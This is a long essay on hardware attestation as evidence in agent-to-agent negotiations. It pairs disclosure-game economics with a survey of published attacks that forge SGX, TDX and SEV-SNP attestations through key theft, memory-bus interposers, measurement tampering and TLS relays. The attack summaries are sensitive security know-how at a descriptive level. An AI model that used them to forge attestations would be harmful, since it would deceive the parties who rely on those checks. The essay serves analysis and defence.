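# Forgeable hardware attestation and disclosure when lying is costly

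## What hardware attestation proves and why hard evidence leads to disclosure

Hardware attestation lets the owner of a computer prove to a distant party which software the computer is running. The processor signs a short report with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for. Cloud customers use these reports to check a rented server before sending it confidential data. A signed report can also serve as evidence in a negotiation, where one side has to decide how far to believe the other's claims. An economic theory of such evidence, dating from the early 1980s, predicts that people who hold proof will show it even when it is unflattering, because others will read silence as bad news. The prediction assumes that nobody can fake the proof, but researchers have repeatedly forged attestation reports.

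Suppose a seller offers a dataset through a software agent that negotiates for her. The dataset has a quality t between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), which the seller knows and the buyer does not. Economists call t the seller's type, the seller the sender of a message, and the buyer its receiver. The two sides have agreed on a test program that reads the dataset and returns t. Because the buyer could copy the data, the seller will not hand it over before payment, so the buyer cannot run the test himself. The seller's agent runs it on the seller's machine, announces t = 0.6, and offers a signed report from the processor as proof that the agreed program produced that number.

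### From program to quote

The program runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that protects code and data from all other software, including the operating system. Intel's first version for ordinary processors, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), appeared in 2015 and protects a single program in what Intel calls an enclave. Intel's later TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

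The buyer's agent starts the exchange by sending the seller's machine a nonce, a random number the agent has never used before. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes attestation as a challenge and a response because the signed answer has to contain the nonce, so the seller cannot replay an earlier answer.

The processor then loads the test program into the TEE and computes a hash of it, called the measurement. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the input changes. The measurement covers the program's initial code and data, according to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE programs from their source code. On SGX it covers the whole memory layout, including the sizes of the stack and heap, as Swami (2017) explained in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*. A measurement describes the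 program as it was when it started and contains nothing about what happened to it afterwards. TDX goes somewhat further, with five measurement registers, four of which software can update during the run.

The program then reads the dataset and computes a score of 0.6. The signed report must also cover this score, because the measurement identifies only the program, not its result. SGX lets a program add 512 bits of its own choosing to the report. A well-designed test program would use them for a hash of the nonce, the score and a fingerprint of the dataset.

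On SGX, the report then goes to the Quoting Enclave, a second enclave on the same chip, which Intel wrote. The Quoting Enclave uses the report's authentication code to confirm that the report came from a real enclave on the same processor, then signs it with the attestation key. The signed result, called a quote, contains the identity and measurement of the program's enclave (*PRA-TLS*, 2026), along with any data the program attached.

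The buyer's agent has never seen this attestation key before, so it uses a chain of certificates to decide whether to trust it. On TDX, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), another Intel enclave signs a certificate for the attestation key, and Intel's own certificates authenticate that enclave's signing key. The chain ends at Intel's root key. The buyer's agent already has the public half of the root key and checks each signature in order, starting from the root.

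The standard check fails without that last link, even if nothing else is wrong. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system for running AI models inside TEEs, used a pre-production Intel machine. Such machines chain to a different root key from the one built into Intel's checking software, so the software could not verify the machine's quotes, and *EnclaveX* skipped verification. Nothing suggests that the machine was faulty, but a buyer who insisted on the standard check would have rejected its quotes.

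The last step is to compare the measurement in the quote with the one the buyer expects. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes TEEs for a task close to the seller's, gives the full test: the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement matches a reference the buyer trusts, and the nonce is fresh. To produce that reference, somebody must read the source code, check that it does what it should, compile it and record the hash. *They don't care about this* concedes that most end users lack the skill, but they can rely on someone else who has done it. *TrustMee* (2026) calls that party a "reference value provider", a term from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. This party is distinct from an "endorser" such as Intel, which vouches for the hardware. The buyer therefore trusts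 at least two other parties instead of the seller's word.

### What a valid quote leaves open

If every check passes, the buyer has good evidence that the agreed program started in the agreed state on a genuine chip, after he sent his nonce, and attached the number 0.6 to its report. This evidence does not establish whether the dataset is any good, which is what he wanted to know.

The measurement identifies a program without assessing it. A test program that awards 0.9 to an empty file still has a valid measurement, and its quote will verify. In *SGX Secure Enclaves in Practice*, one of the first outside reviews of the technology on real hardware, Aumasson and Merino (2016) warned that SGX "will not magically secure insecure software". They also pointed out that outsiders have almost no way to confirm that the processor's internal logic works as Intel describes.

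The seller chooses what the program reads, because all its inputs come through her machine. She could test one dataset and deliver another, but the buyer can detect this by hashing what he receives and comparing the result with the fingerprint in the quote. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the records in the dataset are true, and the quote doesn't record how often the seller ran the test. Suppose the program scores a random sample of the data, with an error spread evenly between −0.05 and +0.05. A seller who runs it twenty times and shows the best result will overstate t by about 0.045 on average, even though every quote is genuine. The buyer can prevent this by having the program use his nonce to select the sample.

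Swami gave an example in which the gap was much wider. A cloud company wanted customers to create their secret keys inside an enclave. The protocol first requested a quote from the enclave and then sent it commands. A dishonest operator could let the real enclave provide the quote and then carry out the later commands outside it, where he could read the keys. The customer's check of the quote would pass but wouldn't protect the keys. This is why the seller's score goes inside the quote, since a score sent alongside a valid quote could have been produced outside the enclave.

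The quote also doesn't show who has physical access to the machine. Aumasson and Merino list physical attacks on the processor among the limitations that Intel documented for SGX. This risk may be tolerable in the cloud, because the company that owns the servers usually has little to gain from breaking into one customer's enclave and much to lose. The seller is a greater risk to the buyer because she owns the machine, can work on it for as long as she likes, and profits from a false quote. *Proof of Cloud* proposes extra checks on the machine's environment to address this.

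Hardware attestation is reliable only if the attestation key stays secret. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign a quote for any program and any score without running anything, and the quote will pass the buyer's checks.

### Why a seller who has proof shows it

If we ignore those gaps for now and assume that the test is sound and nobody can forge a quote, the quote is hard evidence, which a sender can withhold but cannot fake. The main result of the theory is that a seller with a poor dataset cannot pass for average by withholding her quote.

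Suppose a seller's type is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and competition with other buyers forces the buyer to pay exactly the quality he expects. If no seller shows a quote, he pays the average, 0.5. Sellers at 0.6 and 0.8 would get more by showing their quotes, so they do. Only sellers at 0.2 and 0.4 are now silent, so the buyer pays a silent seller 0.3. The 0.4 seller then does better to show her quote too. The 0.2 seller gets 0.2 whether or not she shows hers. Each seller ends up with a price equal to her true quality, a result economists call unraveling. If types are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the price paid to a silent seller falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and on toward 0.

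The rounds only help explain the result. A buyer who can follow the argument treats a silent seller as the worst type from the start. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the result without rounds. Its salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity he sells. He may report the data, conceal them or describe them vaguely, but he may not misreport them. Since he can always reveal everything, he never accepts an outcome worse than full revelation would bring. The buyer may be wrong about a particular product but is right on average. In the four-type example, this means that each seller's price is at least her own t, and that the prices average 0.5. The four values of t also average 0.5, so every price must equal the seller's t.

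The proof assumes that the buyer responds sensibly to what he sees. Milgrom noted another stable outcome, in which the buyer decides to ignore all reports, so the salesman makes only uninformative ones. He ruled it out, arguing that a buyer would not ignore precise, relevant information once he had it. That seems right for attestation too, because a buyer's agent that has a valid quote for 0.8 has no reason to bid as if the quote were missing.

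*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) reached the same conclusion by asking whether laws that force sellers to disclose are needed when fraud is already illegal. Grossman's example is a closed box that could hold from zero to 100 apples. A seller who states that the box contains "at least six" must have exactly six, because with seven she would have said "at least seven". A seller who states nothing has an empty box. Grossman found that even a monopolist with no reputation to protect would disclose everything. His sellers are truthful because the buyer can count the apples after the sale and hold the seller to a guarantee. An attestation quote lets the buyer check the claim before the sale, which suits software agents that may never deal with each other again and may have no court in common. However, this check depends on a signature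 instead of a count of the apples.

### When silence survives

Unfakeable proof alone is not enough to cause unraveling. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists obstacles from earlier work: the sender may have no evidence, disclosing it may be costly, and receivers may be naive about silence. If the buyer in the example assumed that silent sellers were average, the sellers at 0.2 and 0.4 would stay silent and collect 0.5 each.

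Ali and his co-authors add a case in which the sender gains nothing by revealing herself. A customer who proves to a monopolist exactly how much she values a good can expect to be charged that full amount. Disclosure then need not unravel, and outcomes can range widely, from full revelation to none. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies how unraveling can also stop when the receiver has only a few possible responses. Suppose the price is fixed at 0.45 and the buyer can only take the dataset or leave it. If every seller is silent, he expects 0.5 and buys, so no seller has a reason to show a quote, and the 0.2 seller makes her sale.

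Missing evidence is probably the biggest obstacle for attestation. Grossman's customers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box, and Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom remarked that one could relax this assumption by making the amount of data uncertain. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied company managers who withhold news such as earnings forecasts. In his model, as Jiang (2019) summarizes it in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, the sender may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can pretend to have none. A seller's agent can easily lack evidence, because the seller may own no machine with a TEE, or may own one like the EnclaveX team's, whose honest quotes fail the standard check. The buyer cannot tell such a seller from one who is hiding a bad score.

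How much silence this permits is a matter of arithmetic. Let q be the probability that the seller has no evidence, and τ the cutoff below which a seller who has evidence withholds it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give the condition for τ, adapted from a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon. When disclosure is free it reads

q (E[t] − τ) = (1 − q) ∫₀^τ F(x) dx

where E[t] is the average type and F(x) is the share of types below x. The cutoff is also the price of silence, since the seller at the cutoff is indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet. On the left is the amount by which sellers who truly have nothing to show exceed that price on average, weighted by how common they are. On the right is the amount by which the withholders fall short of it. With types spread evenly from 0 to 1 the condition becomes q(1/2 − τ) = (1 − q)τ²/2, and its solution is

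τ = √q / (1 + √q)

The cutoff is about 0.41 if half of all sellers have no evidence, 0.24 if a tenth have none, and 0.09 if one in a hundred has none. Because the cutoff depends on the square root of this share, even a small doubt keeps it well above zero. To push it below 0.1, the buyer has to be about 99 percent sure that the seller could have produced a quote. A marketplace that wants honest disclosure would therefore benefit from admitting only sellers with working TEEs, so that no one can claim to lack one.

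A cost of producing the quote has a similar effect. If every seller has evidence but showing it costs 0.05, sellers with values below 0.10 stay silent. Buyers then pay a silent seller 0.05, which is also what the seller at 0.10 nets by disclosing. Bertomeu and his co-authors treat the two obstacles as one by giving a seller without evidence an infinite cost of disclosure.

### Cheap talk

Without the quote, the seller's agent can announce any t at no cost and with no proof. Economists call such claims cheap talk, and they can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm with one demanding job and one undemanding job, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim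 high ability, and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a case between these, where the sender wants the receiver to overestimate her, but only by a limited amount. In equilibrium she reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. The intervals have to be wide enough that claiming the next one up would exaggerate more than she wants. She conveys less information as the conflict of interest grows.

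Like the Sally who always wants the better job, the seller of the dataset wants the buyer to believe t = 1 whatever her type. Her agent's announcements therefore carry no information, and the buyer pays 0.5 whatever the agent claims. The table shows the price each of the four types receives under the three assumptions so far.

| True quality t | Quote, and the buyer knows the seller has one | Quote, but half of all sellers have none | Cheap talk |
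|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The middle column is for sellers who have a quote; those without one also receive 0.43. The average price across all sellers is 0.5 in every column, so in this example proof moves money from sellers with poor datasets to those with good ones without making sellers richer as a group. This gives sellers a reason to produce good datasets.

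A forgeable quote falls between hard evidence and cheap talk, because a seller can fake it but needs the right equipment or a stolen key, which costs something. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) calls verifiable disclosure and cheap talk "two extremes in a continuum of possibilities" and models the cases between them, with larger lies costing more. In the four-type example, if the buyer believes every quote, the 0.2 seller gains 0.6 by passing for 0.8, before paying for the forgery. If a forgery costs more than 0.6, she won't forge, and the second column of the table still holds. The remaining question is what sellers disclose, and what a sensible buyer believes, when a forgery costs less than 0.6.

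## How attestations have been forged, from Foreshadow to DDRop

A seller whose dataset is worth 0.2 can try to get a quote for 0.8 in three ways. She can steal the attestation key and sign the quote herself. She can trick the processor into signing a false statement. Or she can pass on a true quote from another machine and let the buyer think it describes hers. Researchers have demonstrated all three, and in the fourteen months to November 2026 they published at least eight new forgeries.

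### Stealing the signing key with software

Before 2018, attackers could defeat SGX only through mistakes in particular enclave programs, according to defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (2023). Foreshadow, announced that year, broke SGX itself. It exploited transient execution, in which a processor saves time by working with data before it has finished checking whether a program may see them. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data, and another program can detect them by timing its own reads. Foreshadow used these traces to steal the key with which Intel's Quoting Enclave signs SGX quotes, allowing an attacker to forge any quote. The attacker needed control of the machine's software but didn't have to open the case. Intel patched the flaw and revoked the stolen keys.

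Two years later, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020), in *CacheOut*, took attestation keys from a machine that had all of Intel's patches and that Intel rated as trusted. Their attack, SGAxe, also needed only software. It forced an enclave's data out of the cache and into a leaky buffer, along an undocumented path inside the processor. As a demonstration, the team set up a Twitter bot that would sign a quote for anyone who messaged it, so people who owned no SGX machine could pass attestation. A stolen key therefore works far from the machine it came from, and the thief can share it or rent it out.

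Intel planned to close the leak with an update to the processor's microcode, its built-in low-level instructions, and then invalidate every earlier attestation key through a renewal. Finding a forger was harder because, in some modes, an SGX signature hid which machine had produced it to keep the signer anonymous. A developer who received a false quote might therefore have been unable to trace it.

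A third theft followed in 2022, when ÆPIC Leak again took the Quoting Enclave's keys. It used a simpler bug, in which addresses that software was never supposed to read sometimes returned whatever was in the cache, including an enclave's data. Intel again issued a fix. In 2023, when bugs that break attestation had been turning up every two years, defuse.ca advised readers not to trust any TEE much until such bugs turned up only once every three years or so.

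AMD designed its keys so that a flaw in old firmware (the software built into the hardware) would not endanger newer firmware. Each chip holds a root seed, which must stay secret for this protection to work. At start-up the chip hashes the seed, fewer times for newer firmware, and derives its signing key from the result. Someone who learns the value for version 7 can hash it once more to get the value for version 6, but cannot work back to version 8.

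Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, read the seed on EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They used a flaw that AMD had mentioned without details in a 2021 bulletin to run their own code on the chip's security processor. That code could reach the seed because AMD had protected certain fuses on the chip against reading but not properly against writing. The attacker needs full control of the server's software, including the ability to replace its firmware, but no physical access. The attacker can then sign reports for any firmware version, so requiring the latest version doesn't protect a buyer from this attack. Each seed belongs to one chip, but a forger needs the seed from only one chip. AMD acknowledged the first flaw, asked the researchers not to disclose it until May 12, 2026, and issued a security brief.

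### Why server chips gave up fresh memory

Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak exploited mistakes that Intel could correct, but the thefts of 2025 exploited a deliberate decision that Intel and AMD made when TEEs moved from personal computers to servers.

A processor chip has little room for data, so a TEE keeps most of its contents in separate memory modules, and the processor encrypts whatever it sends there. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that in the version of SGX for personal computers, the encryption varied with every write, so writing the same value twice produced different encrypted data. The processor could also check whether the data it read back was the latest version, a property called freshness.

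Ensuring freshness takes more work as memory grows. The processor has to keep a version number for every block of memory and protect those numbers too, usually with a tree of checks whose top stays on the chip. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, give 512 MB as the limit on protected memory in the PC version and 1 TB as the target for servers. With 64-byte blocks, 512 MB contains about 8 million blocks and 1 TB about 17 billion. If each check covers eight items below it, the tree grows from 8 levels to 12, and reading a single block can require checking several of them. Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly because it was slow.

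Server chips therefore always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext under a given key, and nothing marks the ciphertext as old or new. An attacker who can read the traffic between processor and memory can recognize when a value repeats, and one who can alter the traffic can make the processor accept old data, which still decrypts correctly. Both attacks require an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption on existing chips. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

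### Stealing the key from the memory bus

Signing software often splits its secret key into small pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a table. Under repeatable encryption, every entry has its own recognizable ciphertext, so an observer who sees which entries cross the memory bus can recover the key piece by piece, even if the software has no bugs.

WireTap, which a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue published in October 2025, did this to SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory. The interposer only read memory traffic. The attacker also needed control of the operating system, to control when the enclave ran and what it sent to memory. The team extracted an attestation key from a machine "in fully trusted status", as they told The Hacker News (2025), and SC Media reported that this took under 45 minutes. With the key, they could forge any SGX quote.

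They used it on Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private data inside SGX enclaves and admits any machine with a valid quote. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the team joined the network's test version with a forged attestation and received the seed that its members share. They then advised against admitting arbitrary machines as trusted members.

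Later that month the same group extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to TDX. In the certificate chain described earlier, an Intel enclave certifies each attestation key with its provisioning certification key, which both SGX and TDX depend on. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's best rating. They could then generate their own attestation keys, certify them, and sign quotes for software that ran without any protection. One forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate.

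Forged quotes also undermine the attestations that NVIDIA's graphics processors produce. A remote customer relies on software in the protected virtual machine to confirm that the graphics processor is attached to that machine. If the virtual machine's quote is forged, the customer can't trust this confirmation. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language-model application that passed NVIDIA's check even though it was running outside any TEE. If the seller's test program used an AI model to judge the dataset, the buyer would be relying on both the virtual machine's quote and the graphics processor's attestation.

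The result on AMD was narrower. The team recovered a signing key from a standard cryptography program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the chip's own attestation key. The attack worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. AMD had added this feature to stop a malicious host from reading encrypted memory, but it blocks only software on the server, not a device on the memory bus.

Neither vendor offered a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice issued the day the attack was published, repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

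### Genuine signatures on false statements

A forger who can't copy the key may still get the processor to sign a false statement with it, which produces a genuine signature.

Plundervolt (2019) caused errors in computations inside an enclave. Intel's processors let privileged software adjust their voltage, and lowering it far enough made some multiplications and encryption steps come out wrong. Plundervolt used these errors to recover encryption keys from enclave programs and to cause memory faults in programs that had no bugs. It did not break attestation, although defuse.ca thought a well-engineered version might have. Such an error could change the seller's score while the measurement stayed correct, but she would have trouble choosing the new score because it is hard to control what a faulty multiplication produces. Intel fixed this vulnerability too.

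Attacks on the measurement give her much better control. She writes a program that attaches whatever score she likes, then gets the processor to report the measurement of the agreed test program instead of her own program's. The buyer's agent finds a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the measurement it expected.

The first physical attacks of this type created aliases, two addresses that lead to the same location in memory. The processor protects one address, and the attacker reads or writes through the other. Wilke's dissertation describes how BadRAM, a 2024 attack, used aliases to forge AMD's attestation reports after only brief access to the memory modules, while Intel's SGX and TDX had defenses against it. AMD released firmware updates, listed in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, and recommended memory modules that prevent changes to the data describing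 them.

Battering RAM (2025) got around those defenses. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that creates aliases only after the server has started and checked for them. It works on DDR4 systems. According to Keysight (2025), it let the team falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP and read and write the memory of SGX enclaves. With write access, the seller could run the right program and still change the score just before the program put it in its report. This time AMD declined to act. Its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* places the method outside the published threat model, the list of attackers that a product is supposed to withstand. Intel took the same position, and SecurityWeek reported that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update could fix the vulnerability.

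DDR5 sends its commands in a different format, which makes the alias trick impractical. For about a year, the only known interposer attacks on current servers just observed memory traffic. Then, in September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an interposer that drops writes, leaving the old contents in memory. Without freshness, the processor cannot detect that the update failed. The paper compares encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates.

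On TDX, they made the processor miss updates to the tables that control which memory a virtual machine may access. A virtual machine launched by the attacker could then overwrite the measurement TDX stores in that machine's control record, replacing it with one from a legitimate program. When the machine requested an attestation report, TDX returned a valid report containing the false measurement. The attacker must control the server's software and needs physical access to the hardware once, for a few minutes. After that, she can work entirely through software.

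TDX has a stronger setting, cryptographic integrity, which protects virtual machines from one another. Under the default setting, DDRop could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50 percent chance of success per attempt, and copy its memory. Cryptographic integrity prevents this, but it does not prevent the forged measurement, because the attacker is tampering with her own virtual machine, whose record the processor encrypts under her own key. The stronger setting therefore helps a cloud customer worried about spying, but not a buyer worried about a lying seller. De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD in advance. They demonstrated the forged measurement only on TDX, though dropped writes also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD.

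Two attacks on AMD reach the same result without an interposer. When an AMD server starts, a security coprocessor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The table is supposed to keep the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, away from protected pages. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, showed that a malicious BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, could misdirect the coprocessor's writes and leave the table improperly set up. The hypervisor could then tamper with protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The researchers told AMD in August 2025 and went public in April 2026. AMD acknowledged and fixed the flaw.

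The fix did not help against Mior, which an ETH Zurich team that included some of the same researchers made public in November 2026. Mior sends the coprocessor's writes to a device such as a graphics card, and the card returns the expected values if the coprocessor checks them. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes a test in which the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless image. The team ran the attack on a single recent processor and considers two earlier generations potentially affected. AMD lists new security firmware dated August 12, but planned to send server makers the platform firmware for Mior only in December. (Skyfall, which a different team disclosed in the same week, reads data from protected virtual machines and forges nothing.)

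Faking a measurement gives a forger less freedom than stealing a key. She has to keep the doctored machine running, and every false quote carries that machine's signature. With a stolen key, she can sign on any computer or let others sign for her. The difference hardly matters in the sale of a single dataset, because either method lets her attest to any score from 0 to 1.

### Genuine quotes from another machine

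An attacker can relay a quote without tampering with the TEE that produced it. The 2018 paper *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* described this problem, in which a compromised machine presents a third system's properties as its own. The buyer's nonce does not prevent this, because the impostor can forward it to a genuine TEE and return the answer.

This matters most when a client wants to send secrets to a TEE. The client opens an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, and needs to know that the other end is inside the TEE that produced the quote. In attested TLS, the server presents its quote during the handshake, while the two sides are still setting up the connection. A common safeguard is to put a fingerprint of the server's TLS key into the quote. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) explains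 that an impostor with a different TLS key then fails the check because the fingerprints do not match, while one who only relays the encrypted traffic cannot read it.

The safeguard fails if the impostor has the server's private TLS key. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, presented in July 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) analyzed attested TLS with a protocol-checking program. They listed seven ways of tying a quote to a connection, using the client's nonces, the server's public key, a value derived from the start of the handshake, or combinations of these. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that none of the seven prevented relays. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

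Sardar and colleagues attribute the problem to attesting during the handshake, when the client ties the quote to a server whose identity it has not yet established. A quote at this stage can cover at most the keys that protect the handshake, but the client later sends its secrets under different keys. They conclude that the server has to attest after the handshake. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another approach, in which the client attests the origin of the server's key for the current session and withholds sensitive traffic until the check succeeds.

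The difficulty of a relay depends on the design. If the quote contains only the client's nonce, the attacker only has to forward it. For the flaw in Cocos AI, NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* notes that the attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS key through physical access, transient execution or other leaks. The weaknesses that expose attestation keys can therefore also expose TLS keys. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026. The suggested precautions, such as up-to-date firmware and stricter checks on the contents of a report, reduce the risk but do not remove it.

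A relay does little to help the seller of the dataset lie about it. The quote contains her score and a fingerprint of the data, so a genuine quote from somebody else's machine still contains the true score. A seller who owns no TEE could honestly rent one and pass on its quote. Relays become dangerous when the buyer has something to hide. For example, his agent might reveal its highest price only to a program built to keep it secret, and ask for a quote as proof that it is connected to that program. With a relayed quote and the TLS key, the seller could learn the price herself.

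### The dispute over physical attacks

The vendors' responses depend mostly on how the attacker gains access. The table lists the software attacks first, then the relay attack, then the attacks that require physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker can forge | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Software | Any SGX quote | Patch, stolen keys revoked |
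| Plundervolt (2019) | Software | Faulty results from a genuine program | Patch |
| SGAxe (2020) | Software | Any SGX quote | Patch, renewal of all keys |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Software | Any SGX quote | Patch |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Software, including the BIOS | AMD reports | Patch |
| AMD root seed (May 2026) | Software, including firmware | Any report from that chip | Security brief |
| Mior (November 2026) | Software, including the BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | AMD measurements | Firmware, partly still due in December |
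| Attested TLS relay (2026) | In most designs, the server's TLS key | Which machine the client has reached | No patch when Cocos AI's entry appeared |
| BadRAM (2024) | Memory modules | AMD reports | Firmware |
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer | Any SGX quote | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer | AMD reports, contents of SGX memory | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer | Any SGX or TDX quote | Out of scope |
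| DDRop (September 2026) | Interposer | TDX measurements | Advance notice to Intel and AMD, whose existing exclusion covers interposers |

Intel and AMD say that whoever runs the server is responsible for its physical security. This makes sense for a data center, where guards, cameras and locked racks keep most attackers away from the hardware. It also reflects the limits of current chips, since no update will restore freshness.

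Researchers have not always defined the threat model that way. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) interpreted the standard SGX threat model as trusting only the processor package and the protected program. It therefore counted people who tap the memory bus as attackers, including a cloud provider's employees and users attacking their own computers. The attack revealed only which addresses a program used.

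The main reply to the vendors, made by Chuang and colleagues, is that many applications adopt TEEs precisely because they do not want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a valid quote, so the operator whom the quote is supposed to restrain has physical access to the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that data centers are vulnerable too, because a technician can install an interposer, somebody can plant one while the server is in transit, and law enforcement can compel access.

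I think, as the record stands, the two sides disagree less about the facts than about who should bear the risk.

Intel and AMD both accept that an interposer defeats their current chips, but they exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. The seller owns the machine and can install an interposer, so neither company promises to protect the buyer from a quote she forges that way.

Operators of real systems have responded to these attacks in different ways. Chuang and colleagues tested TEE.fail on BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain inside TDX. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Flashbots, responding for BuilderNet, objected that the team had attacked a non-production copy in a laboratory, and said that the attacks required no change to its threat model. This response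 is reasonable for a network that chooses its operators, but not for one that accepts any machine with a valid quote. Some networks of the second kind now also check where a machine is.

Public lists of security flaws are a poor guide to these attacks. Most software flaws receive a severity score out of 10 and a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared international catalog. According to Sardar and colleagues, neither WireTap nor TEE.fail received a number, while BadRAM scored 5.3, Fabricked 5.9 and their own relay flaw 7.5. A buyer who searched the catalog for problems with the seller's processor would find no entry for WireTap or TEE.fail, the attacks that extracted Intel's signing keys by monitoring the memory bus.

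Nobody has reported a criminal using these forgeries. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that TEE.fail had been used in real attacks, and van Schaik and colleagues knew of no abuse of SGAxe. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because a quote signed with a stolen key passes the same checks as a genuine one, and SGAxe leaves no trace in ordinary log files.

Better memory encryption would stop the interposers described here, but it would not make a TEE safe from the machine's owner. As defuse.ca argues, the processor has to hold data somewhere to work on it, so a sufficiently sophisticated physical attack can always reach it. A TEE can therefore only make forgery more expensive for the owner.

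## Manufacturer keys, revocation and checks on where a machine is

Intel could forge a quote without attacking a chip. The buyer's agent accepts an attestation key because a chain of certificates connects it to Intel's root key. If Intel generated an attestation key on an ordinary computer and issued the usual certificates for it, the agent would accept that key too. Intel could then sign a quote for any program and any score. AMD could do the same for its own processors.

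### Who can sign without breaking a chip

An employee with access to Intel's signing systems, or a thief who copied one of the keys, could also produce false quotes. The damage depends on which key the thief has. Intel's root key certifies intermediate keys, which certify individual machines. A thief with an intermediate key could certify machines that do not exist. Intel could revoke that key, but every honest machine certified under it would need a new certificate. No higher key can revoke the root key, so if a thief copied it, somebody would have to replace its public half in every receiver's software.

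A government with authority over a chip maker might order it to sign, or to hand over keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* raises this possibility as speculation. Its author reasons that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep secret key material for every processor they ship, because they need it to certify the chips, and that a national security letter could force them to disclose it. The US government uses these letters to demand records while forbidding the recipient to mention the demand, and it issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. They cover only certain business records, such as subscriber and billing information, so obtaining a signing key would probably take another kind of order. The government would need only that key to forge a quote, but to read a customer's protected data it would also need help from the company that runs the server.

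Some cloud customers rely on the cloud company's signature instead of the chip maker's. Attestations from Amazon's Nitro system chain to Amazon's own root key. Microsoft's Azure service checks the chip's evidence and sends the customer a signed verdict. Either company could sign a false statement as easily as Intel could.

Anyone who already controls a signing key can produce another false quote with a fraction of a second of computing, so the remaining deterrent is the risk of exposure. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google until 2025, argued that no cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy the business.

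The same quote is therefore strong evidence from one seller and weak evidence from another. Suppose a dataset is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8. Every seller with a 0.8 dataset shows a genuine quote, and a fraction f of the sellers with 0.2 datasets show a forged quote for 0.8. The average quality behind a quote for 0.8 is

(0.8 + 0.2f) / (1 + f)

If the seller is a small business with no influence over Intel, f might be 0.01, and the buyer can pay 0.79. If the seller is an agency of a government that can compel Intel to sign, f could be close to 1, and the buyer can pay only about 0.5, the same as without a quote.

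### What one stolen key can do

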